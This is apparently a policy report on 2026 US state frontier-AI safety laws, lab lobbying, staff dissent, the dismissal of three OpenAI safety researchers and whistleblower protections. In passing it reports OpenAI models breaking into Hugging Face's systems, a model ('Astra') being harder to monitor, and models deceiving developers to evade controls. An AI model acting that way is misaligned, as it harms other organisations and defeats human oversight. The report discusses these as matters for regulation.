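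By 2026 OpenAI had become much more supportive of state AI safety laws. It and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded labs from liability for catastrophic harm, and that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, later called that blanket support an oversight. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says OpenAI's new strategy, which it calls "reverse federalism", is to build a national standard out of matching state laws.

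Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 315, arguing that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. That is a fair description of the auditing profession in 2026, but the delay until 2028 gives it time to develop. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee that the state would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations", Capitol News Illinois reported. Despite these objections, the House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

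The labs' support is weaker evidence of conviction than it looks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do. A lab that already publishes a framework loses little when the law makes its rivals publish one too. The audit requirement is riskier for labs, since an auditor might find that a lab hasn't done what it promised.

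### What each group gets

Safety critics get the most from these laws, but less than a quick reading suggests. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and it probably didn't oblige OpenAI to report the break-in. Its definition of a critical safety incident requires one of the following:

- a death or injury, caused by a loss of control or by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights
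- harm on the catastrophic scale
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Because nobody was injured, the break-in would have counted only if the models had deceived OpenAI in that specific way. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a shorter deadline wouldn't have helped. Legislators could fix this by adding any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems to the definition.

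Critics of concentrated power get a partial view of what labs do in private. A lab must publish a report on a model it gives selected partners to use, which would probably cover a release like Mythos Preview's. If the lab keeps the model to itself, state officials get a confidential summary of any risk assessment and the public gets nothing. Outsiders would still not know what the lab's leaders could do that others couldn't. The ownership rules add a little information. A private lab such as OpenAI must name anyone who owns 5% or more. A listed company need only name holders of at least 50%, but federal securities rules already make most investors with more than 5% identify themselves.

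Competition critics get the least. A lab's report on a new model must state any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use, which would help customers plan. But Anthropic could plausibly have argued that its hidden limit on Fable 5, which affected fewer than 0.1% of organisations, was not generally applicable. The Illinois auditor will check compliance with rules about catastrophes, and those rules don't require the auditor to check whether a lab has used a customer's data to build a competing product or keeps its best model for its own software.

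### Where agreement breaks down

#### Small firms

Audits and frameworks cost money, so all three states apply most of their rules only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue, including that of affiliates, above $500 million the year before. These thresholds exempt nearly all startups, and the three laws share almost identical definitions. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes President Trump's complaint that 50 different state regimes would burden startups most. That is a reasonable worry about AI regulation in general, but a weak objection to these three laws.

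Safety critics have more reason to object, because a revenue threshold also exempts a well-funded lab that sells little. That lab must still report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to have a framework, send summaries of internal risks or undergo an audit. If it never releases a model, it doesn't have to publish a report either, so it could build a frontier model while telling the state almost nothing.

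Brundage and colleagues point out that exemptions can also disadvantage careful companies, because an audited lab pays costs that an exempt rival doesn't. They think audits will partly offset this by helping labs win cautious customers and get insurance. That seems plausible for sales to banks and governments, but less so for cheap consumer products.

#### Secrets

A full account of how a model got around its safeguards could help someone repeat the breach, and a description of a training method could help a rival copy it. The three states therefore let labs redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A lab must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

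The states also exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public records laws. New York will publish anonymised totals from 2028, and Illinois from 2029, so readers won't be able to tell which lab had an accident. Safety critics may accept this if competent officials see the originals. Critics who distrust both executives and officials gain much less, because both groups can see information that the public can't. Illinois can also pass incident reports to the federal government. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, critics of concentrated power could reasonably fear that a rule requiring full details of labs' internal models would give federal officials a list of what to demand.

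#### Who may act

None of the three state laws lets a state block a release because the model is too dangerous, or gives members of the public a new right to sue. An attorney general can sue a lab for failing to publish or report what the law requires, or for failing to follow its own framework. New York and Illinois cap the fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company that has to publish a framework, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

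A lab's main obligation is to follow a framework it writes itself, so a specific promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes a lab's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could meaningfully test. A lab can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Such a rule would allow Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop a unilateral safety commitment, provided the company explained the decision.

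*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to go further, giving AI companies a legal duty of care and the federal government power to stop unsafe releases. Many safety critics would welcome that power. But critics of concentrated power would ask who controls it, particularly after the secretive restrictions on Fable 5, and founders would worry about delays. The draft would also override state AI laws, so disclosure rules that all three groups could support might disappear.

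### Why broad coalitions ask for little

If each of the three groups rejects two provisions of a ten-provision bill, and they all reject different ones, only four provisions remain. Those that only produce information tend to survive, because people can agree to collect evidence while expecting it to support different conclusions. A safety critic may expect disclosure to strengthen the case for a slowdown, while a founder may expect it to show that the labs' restrictions are mostly commercial.

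Open letters also make limited requests. "We Will Not Be Divided" named only two military uses, and "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the means to slow down without asking anyone to do so.

Groups can instead trade, each accepting something it dislikes in return for something it wants. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 tried this by combining twice-yearly audits of the leading labs with a three-year freeze on state laws governing AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), although one of its two authors was a Democrat. A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Accepting the trade meant giving up existing state laws for a federal system that had not yet been set up.

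State legislators mostly narrowed their bills. California's SB 1047 would have made developers liable for some harms, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the next year's bills in California, New York and Michigan all moved away from that liability. This was a large concession, because liability would have given labs a reason to be careful even when no official was watching.

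New York's original RAISE Act would have barred some dangerous releases. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that labs would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and give the attorney general their unredacted safety plans on request. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version largely follows California's law. Her complaint has some merit, since the ban depended on the term "unreasonable risk", which is hard to define for a new technology. But New York could have made that standard more specific instead of dropping the ban.

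The laws' sponsors don't think disclosure is enough. On 3 September 2026, five legislators from the three states called on every frontier lab to immediately create a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the labs would negotiate together and third parties would verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026).

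This request is much stronger than anything in their laws, and it mainly serves the safety motive. Power critics would support the outside verification but not a negotiation in which the labs set the terms. Founders would see competitors agreeing on how fast to improve their products. The sponsors said the framework shouldn't replace government action, which partly answers these objections, but they gave customers and the public no role in the talks.

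Narrow laws can still lead to broader ones. California passed disclosure rules after its liability bill failed, and Illinois added an audit requirement less than a year later. That is reasonably fast for legislation, but labs release new models every few months, and the first required audit in Illinois won't begin until 2028.

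## How motives shape resignations, letters and lobbying

Until stronger laws take effect, much of the pressure on the labs comes from people who resign, sign letters, sue, change suppliers or fund political campaigns. The economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a failing organisation in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as customers do when they buy elsewhere and employees do when they resign. Voice means trying to change the organisation by complaining, arguing or organising.

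Exit is simple, but managers learn from it only that something is wrong. Voice can show them what is wrong, but it takes effort and they can ignore it. Managers take complaints more seriously when the person complaining could credibly leave. If leaving is too easy, though, the people who care most go first and nobody is left to complain. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway kept serving its customers badly after lorries began to compete with it, partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries. His third term, loyalty, is the attachment that keeps people in an organisation long enough to try voice.

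Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Some of its most safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, and others resigned in 2024. Each departure may have been justified, but it left fewer people inside to object to later decisions.

### Who can really leave?

How the three groups of critics behave depends a good deal on whether leaving a lab solves their problem. A startup that switches from Claude to Gemini no longer pays Anthropic's prices, but a researcher who resigns from Anthropic because its models might kill everyone is in as much danger as before. Hirschman made the same point about schools, noting that parents who move their child to a private school still have to live among people who were taught in public ones.

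For a safety critic, resigning does good only if it changes what the lab does or what other people do about the lab. Staying lets safety staff examine unreleased models, object before a launch and do research that requires frontier systems. If they leave, the lab might replace them with someone less worried. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, several colleagues agreed publicly with much of his warning and kept their jobs.

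This argument can always justify staying longer, because the worse a lab behaves, the more important it seems to have a conscientious person there. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. He thought that when dissenters stay in an organisation, their objections become predictable and easy to discount. A researcher can guard against staying too long by deciding in advance what would make them leave.

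Critics of concentrated power object that even when staff persuade an executive to behave well, the executive still decides. On 11 September Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was "allowed to say" so, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). A power critic would object that an employer who allows criticism can stop allowing it. These critics therefore look for someone who can overrule executives, as former OpenAI staff did when they took their objections to a court and two attorneys general. This route is slow and often fails, and it can leave officials with too much power instead.

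Critics concerned about competition can leave a lab most easily. Figma, for example, uses several companies' models and can move work between them, though switching takes engineering time and the replacement may be worse. Those who can't switch can lobby, as many signatories of the open-weights letter did, or found a rival lab. A new lab frees its founders from their supplier, but it needs billions of dollars and adds another competitor to the race that safety critics fear.

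| Route | Who tends to use it | Cost to the critic | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing inside a lab | Safety critics | Managers' goodwill, sometimes the job | A test, a launch or a company policy |
| Resigning publicly | Safety and power critics | Salary, unvested shares and access | Public attention and colleagues' opinions |
| Signing an open letter | All three | Usually little, unless few others sign | What companies and officials feel able to support |
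| Going to courts or legislators | Power critics | Legal fees and years of work | Rules that executives can't waive |
| Switching supplier | Competition critics | Engineering work, perhaps a weaker model | Prices and contract terms |
| Founding a rival | Competition critics, some safety critics | Years of work and a great deal of capital | Who leads the market |

The routes work better together. In the dispute over data retention, some customers refused to use Fable 5 while others told Anthropic what would satisfy them, and the company changed its terms in less than three months. If everyone had left without explanation, Anthropic would have known it was losing business but might not have known how to win it back.

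### Brockman's political donations

OpenAI's staff probably had their clearest success of 2026 in an argument about political donations. In 2025 Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. This gift was separate from the donation to a pro-Trump fund that Dario Amodei called "evil".

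Leading the Future opposes candidates who want stricter regulation of AI and data centres. It campaigned successfully against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). The group had said the Brockmans would give another $25 million in 2026.

Some OpenAI employees saw Greg Brockman's donation to an AI super PAC as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post on the subject on 1 June. In the published post, OpenAI wrote that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days after it appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and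 that he had no plans to give more "at this time". The public didn't learn of this until 30 September, when The New York Times obtained the message. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC* (Stan, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report.

In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up to oppose Leading the Future. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given, so the employees' complaints probably mattered much more than their money.

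The Guardrails Alliance credited Brockman's reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Yildirim puts more weight on the outside pressure, because voters had turned against AI and data centres and any link to Leading the Future had become an embarrassment. Brockman wrote to staff in June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and before more than 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse the super PAC's money, so neither event can explain his decision. Leading the Future had expected the second payment in the first quarter, however, so it was already late by June, and he may have had other doubts.

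Brockman said he made the decision because of its effect on people at OpenAI, and he told them months before anyone else knew. Staff pressure was probably an important cause, although public hostility may be one reason staff cared so much.

The reversal did little to weaken Leading the Future. The super PAC kept the first $25 million and had received twice that amount from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. By late October it was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Taiwanese summary of Reuters' reporting.

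鉅亨網 also reports that Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes a federal law that would stop states from making their own AI safety rules. A critic concerned about safety may well prefer Anthropic's side, but one concerned about concentrated power has reason to dislike both donations, because both let an AI company, or people made rich by AI, help choose the legislators who will regulate the industry. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave their own money. That answers the charge that the company was lobbying in secret, but not this wider objection.

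### Did staff change OpenAI's policy?

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a Californian bill on independent audits. By September, according to Yildirim, it was also supporting two bipartisan bills that would require audits of AI labs.

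An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company valued internal debate, but that its policies ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. Internal debate and technical evidence can both explain those policies, because researchers usually see what a new model can do before executives do. When researchers report that a model is dangerous, they both inform the company and put pressure on it.

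Other causes probably mattered at least as much. The summer's break-ins made it harder to argue that labs needed no supervision, and the public had become more hostile to AI. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it in their favour. OpenAI's plan to build a national standard out of matching state laws fits that description, and it would make commercial sense even if no employee had complained.

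The claim also comes mainly from people who would like to have influence, or to be seen to have it. Curi found some support for it from a source close to the Trump administration, who complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. That source had no wish to flatter the researchers, but may have found it easier to blame them than to accept that the company's leaders had changed their minds. A White House official, by contrast, called OpenAI an incredible partner.

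A better test of staff influence would be a case where staff demands conflicted with a strong commercial interest, and the Pentagon agreement came close. OpenAI accepted it while employees were publicly asking their leaders to hold out, although it later added wording on the surveillance of Americans. These cases suggest that staff can speed up a change that executives already have other reasons to make, but usually can't force an expensive one. Staff probably deserve a modest share of the credit for the state bills.

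### Scarce skills and leverage

Some staff have much more influence than others. Curi reports that competition for the best AI researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Some researchers also have favourable vesting schedules, which reduce what they lose by leaving, and the labs let them speak freely on X. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers.

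In Hirschman's terms, these researchers have a strong voice because they have an easy exit. If one of them resigns, the lab loses rare knowledge and a rival probably gains it. A recruiter or an account executive who makes the same complaint is much easier to replace. Open letters reduce this inequality a little, since a company can't easily punish hundreds of people and the famous signatories protect the others.

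Even among researchers, leverage probably depends on what they work on. If the people who train a lab's models leave, its products will soon suffer. Losing the people who study the models' dangers may do more harm in the long run, but is less likely to reduce the lab's sales that year.

Staff don't always use the threat of leaving to promote safety. In November 2023, OpenAI staff threatened to leave, many of them posting the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and helped to defeat the board, the only body with formal authority over Sam Altman. Critics of concentrated power should therefore be uneasy about relying on elite researchers, even when they like the results. The public didn't choose these researchers and can't remove them, and the researchers' interests may differ from everyone else's.

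Researchers' influence also makes the labs harder to negotiate with. According to Curi, researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Officials complain that companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. A government that wants a lasting agreement with a lab may now need the consent of its leading scientists as well as its chief executive.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

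On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were safety researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. All three had recently publicly warned about AI. Balesni had posted in September that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times reported that the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. On 9 October OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details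 (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The three employees described their cases in posts on X and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in. He says the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. In his view, talking to METR was his job.
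- **Wang** says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which includes being able to read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from what he shared, kept his managers informed and believed that senior leaders supported the work.

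Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three denied leaking information to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about concerns that the Astra model was harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their efforts to negotiate limits with other labs.

#### Weighing the two accounts

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have sent METR something that a rule prohibited while sincerely thinking that his job required it. This is especially plausible if the letter is right that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation. Wang accepts that she opened a message she wasn't meant to see, but gives an innocent explanation.

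No public evidence shows whether OpenAI would have dismissed quieter employees for the same conduct, so retaliation is neither established nor ruled out. Dismissing three outspoken safety staff at once looks suspicious, particularly when two of them had helped to investigate the company's worst accident. But public criticism had become common among OpenAI's safety staff by then, and the company kept many other critics. A lab also has good reasons to control what information leaves the company, and employers often avoid publishing details of alleged misconduct for legal reasons.

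An independent reviewer could learn much more. METR presumably has copies of what Korbak sent, and OpenAI's safety committee could compare these cases with how the company treated similar breaches by other staff.

Even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues if they don't know what the offence was. An employee who isn't sure what is allowed may decide to tell an auditor as little as possible. That would weaken the embedded evaluators Altman promised in September, who will depend on staff being willing to talk to them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep that promise, to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The last request seems sensible whichever side is right about the dismissals.

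On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. A letter from legislators can embarrass a company, but it gives a dismissed employee no legal rights.

### What the law protects

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement weakened both of Hirschman's remedies, exit and voice, because people who signed it promised never to disparage the company and so had to keep quiet about why they had left. OpenAI had also threatened to take away the shares of people who refused to sign, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. That month it dropped the threat and released most former staff from the promise.

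Kokotajlo was one of the thirteen current and former lab employees who published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" that June. They asked the labs to:

- stop using agreements that prohibit criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other routes have failed

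The signatories wanted promises from the companies because the law gave them so little protection. Most American whistleblower laws for private employees protect only those who report a breach of the law, and many of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve one. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that New York is an exception among the states. A federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, but it covers only government employees.

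#### California's SB 53

California partly filled the gap in January 2026 with SB 53, which prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these employees from making such reports. The same protections cover reports of violations of the Act, such as a large lab's failure to follow its published safety framework.

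The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true. If the employee then shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps with the main difficulty in cases like those at OpenAI, where only the employer knows why it made the decision.

The protection also covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to journalists or the public. The danger must also meet the same high threshold of deaths or damage used in the rest of the Act.

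Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably had jobs that qualified for protection, but METR isn't on the list of protected recipients, so Korbak's messages to METR would not be protected merely because they concerned safety. The three would have a better case if they had warned their managers about a catastrophic danger and could show that the warning contributed to their dismissal. They don't identify such a warning in their letter.

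#### The federal proposal

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI workers and cover dangers to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. Current law might not protect that person, but the bill probably would. It would also prevent companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration.

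In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress has to pass that bill, so the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The Washington Sun reported that legislators were still arguing over other parts of the bill on 3 December, so the protections had not yet become law by that route.

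Congress might also unintentionally remove the protections SB 53 gives employees if it overrode state AI laws without passing an equivalent federal rule.

#### Which concerns count

| An employee's concern | SB 53 | The federal proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A model could help to cause a catastrophe | Covered, if the right employee tells the right person | Covered |
| A model could seriously harm a few people | Probably not covered | Covered if the danger is substantial and specific |
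| A large lab is ignoring its own published safety framework | Covered | Covered if this creates such a danger or breaks federal law |
| A lab is doing lawful military or surveillance work | Not covered | Not covered unless it creates such a danger |
| A lab has too much power over its customers | Not covered | Not covered unless it breaks federal law in developing or selling AI |

Both measures mainly help critics who are motivated by safety. Caitlin Kalinowski's complaint about how OpenAI reached its Pentagon agreement was serious, but it did not describe a crime or a specific danger. Either measure would give little legal protection to an employee who made the same complaint and stayed.

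Older laws protect some other critics. A 2020 federal law protects employees who report criminal antitrust offences such as price-fixing, but it wouldn't cover an engineer who thinks a lab is unfairly undercutting its own customers. Anthropic's stock market listing brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report shareholder fraud at listed companies. The Act might protect an employee who reported that Anthropic had lied to investors about its safeguards. These laws don't protect startup founders who complain about a supplier, because they aren't its employees. A lab can generally drop a critical customer if the contract allows it.

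Legislators have a reason to keep the protections narrow, because a law that covered every objection to a company's strategy would let an employee reveal trade secrets over an ordinary disagreement. But some complaints about power would meet even a strict test. For example, the federal proposal would probably protect an engineer who found and reported that executives had secretly made a model meant for the military loyal to themselves, because that would be a substantial and specific danger to national security.
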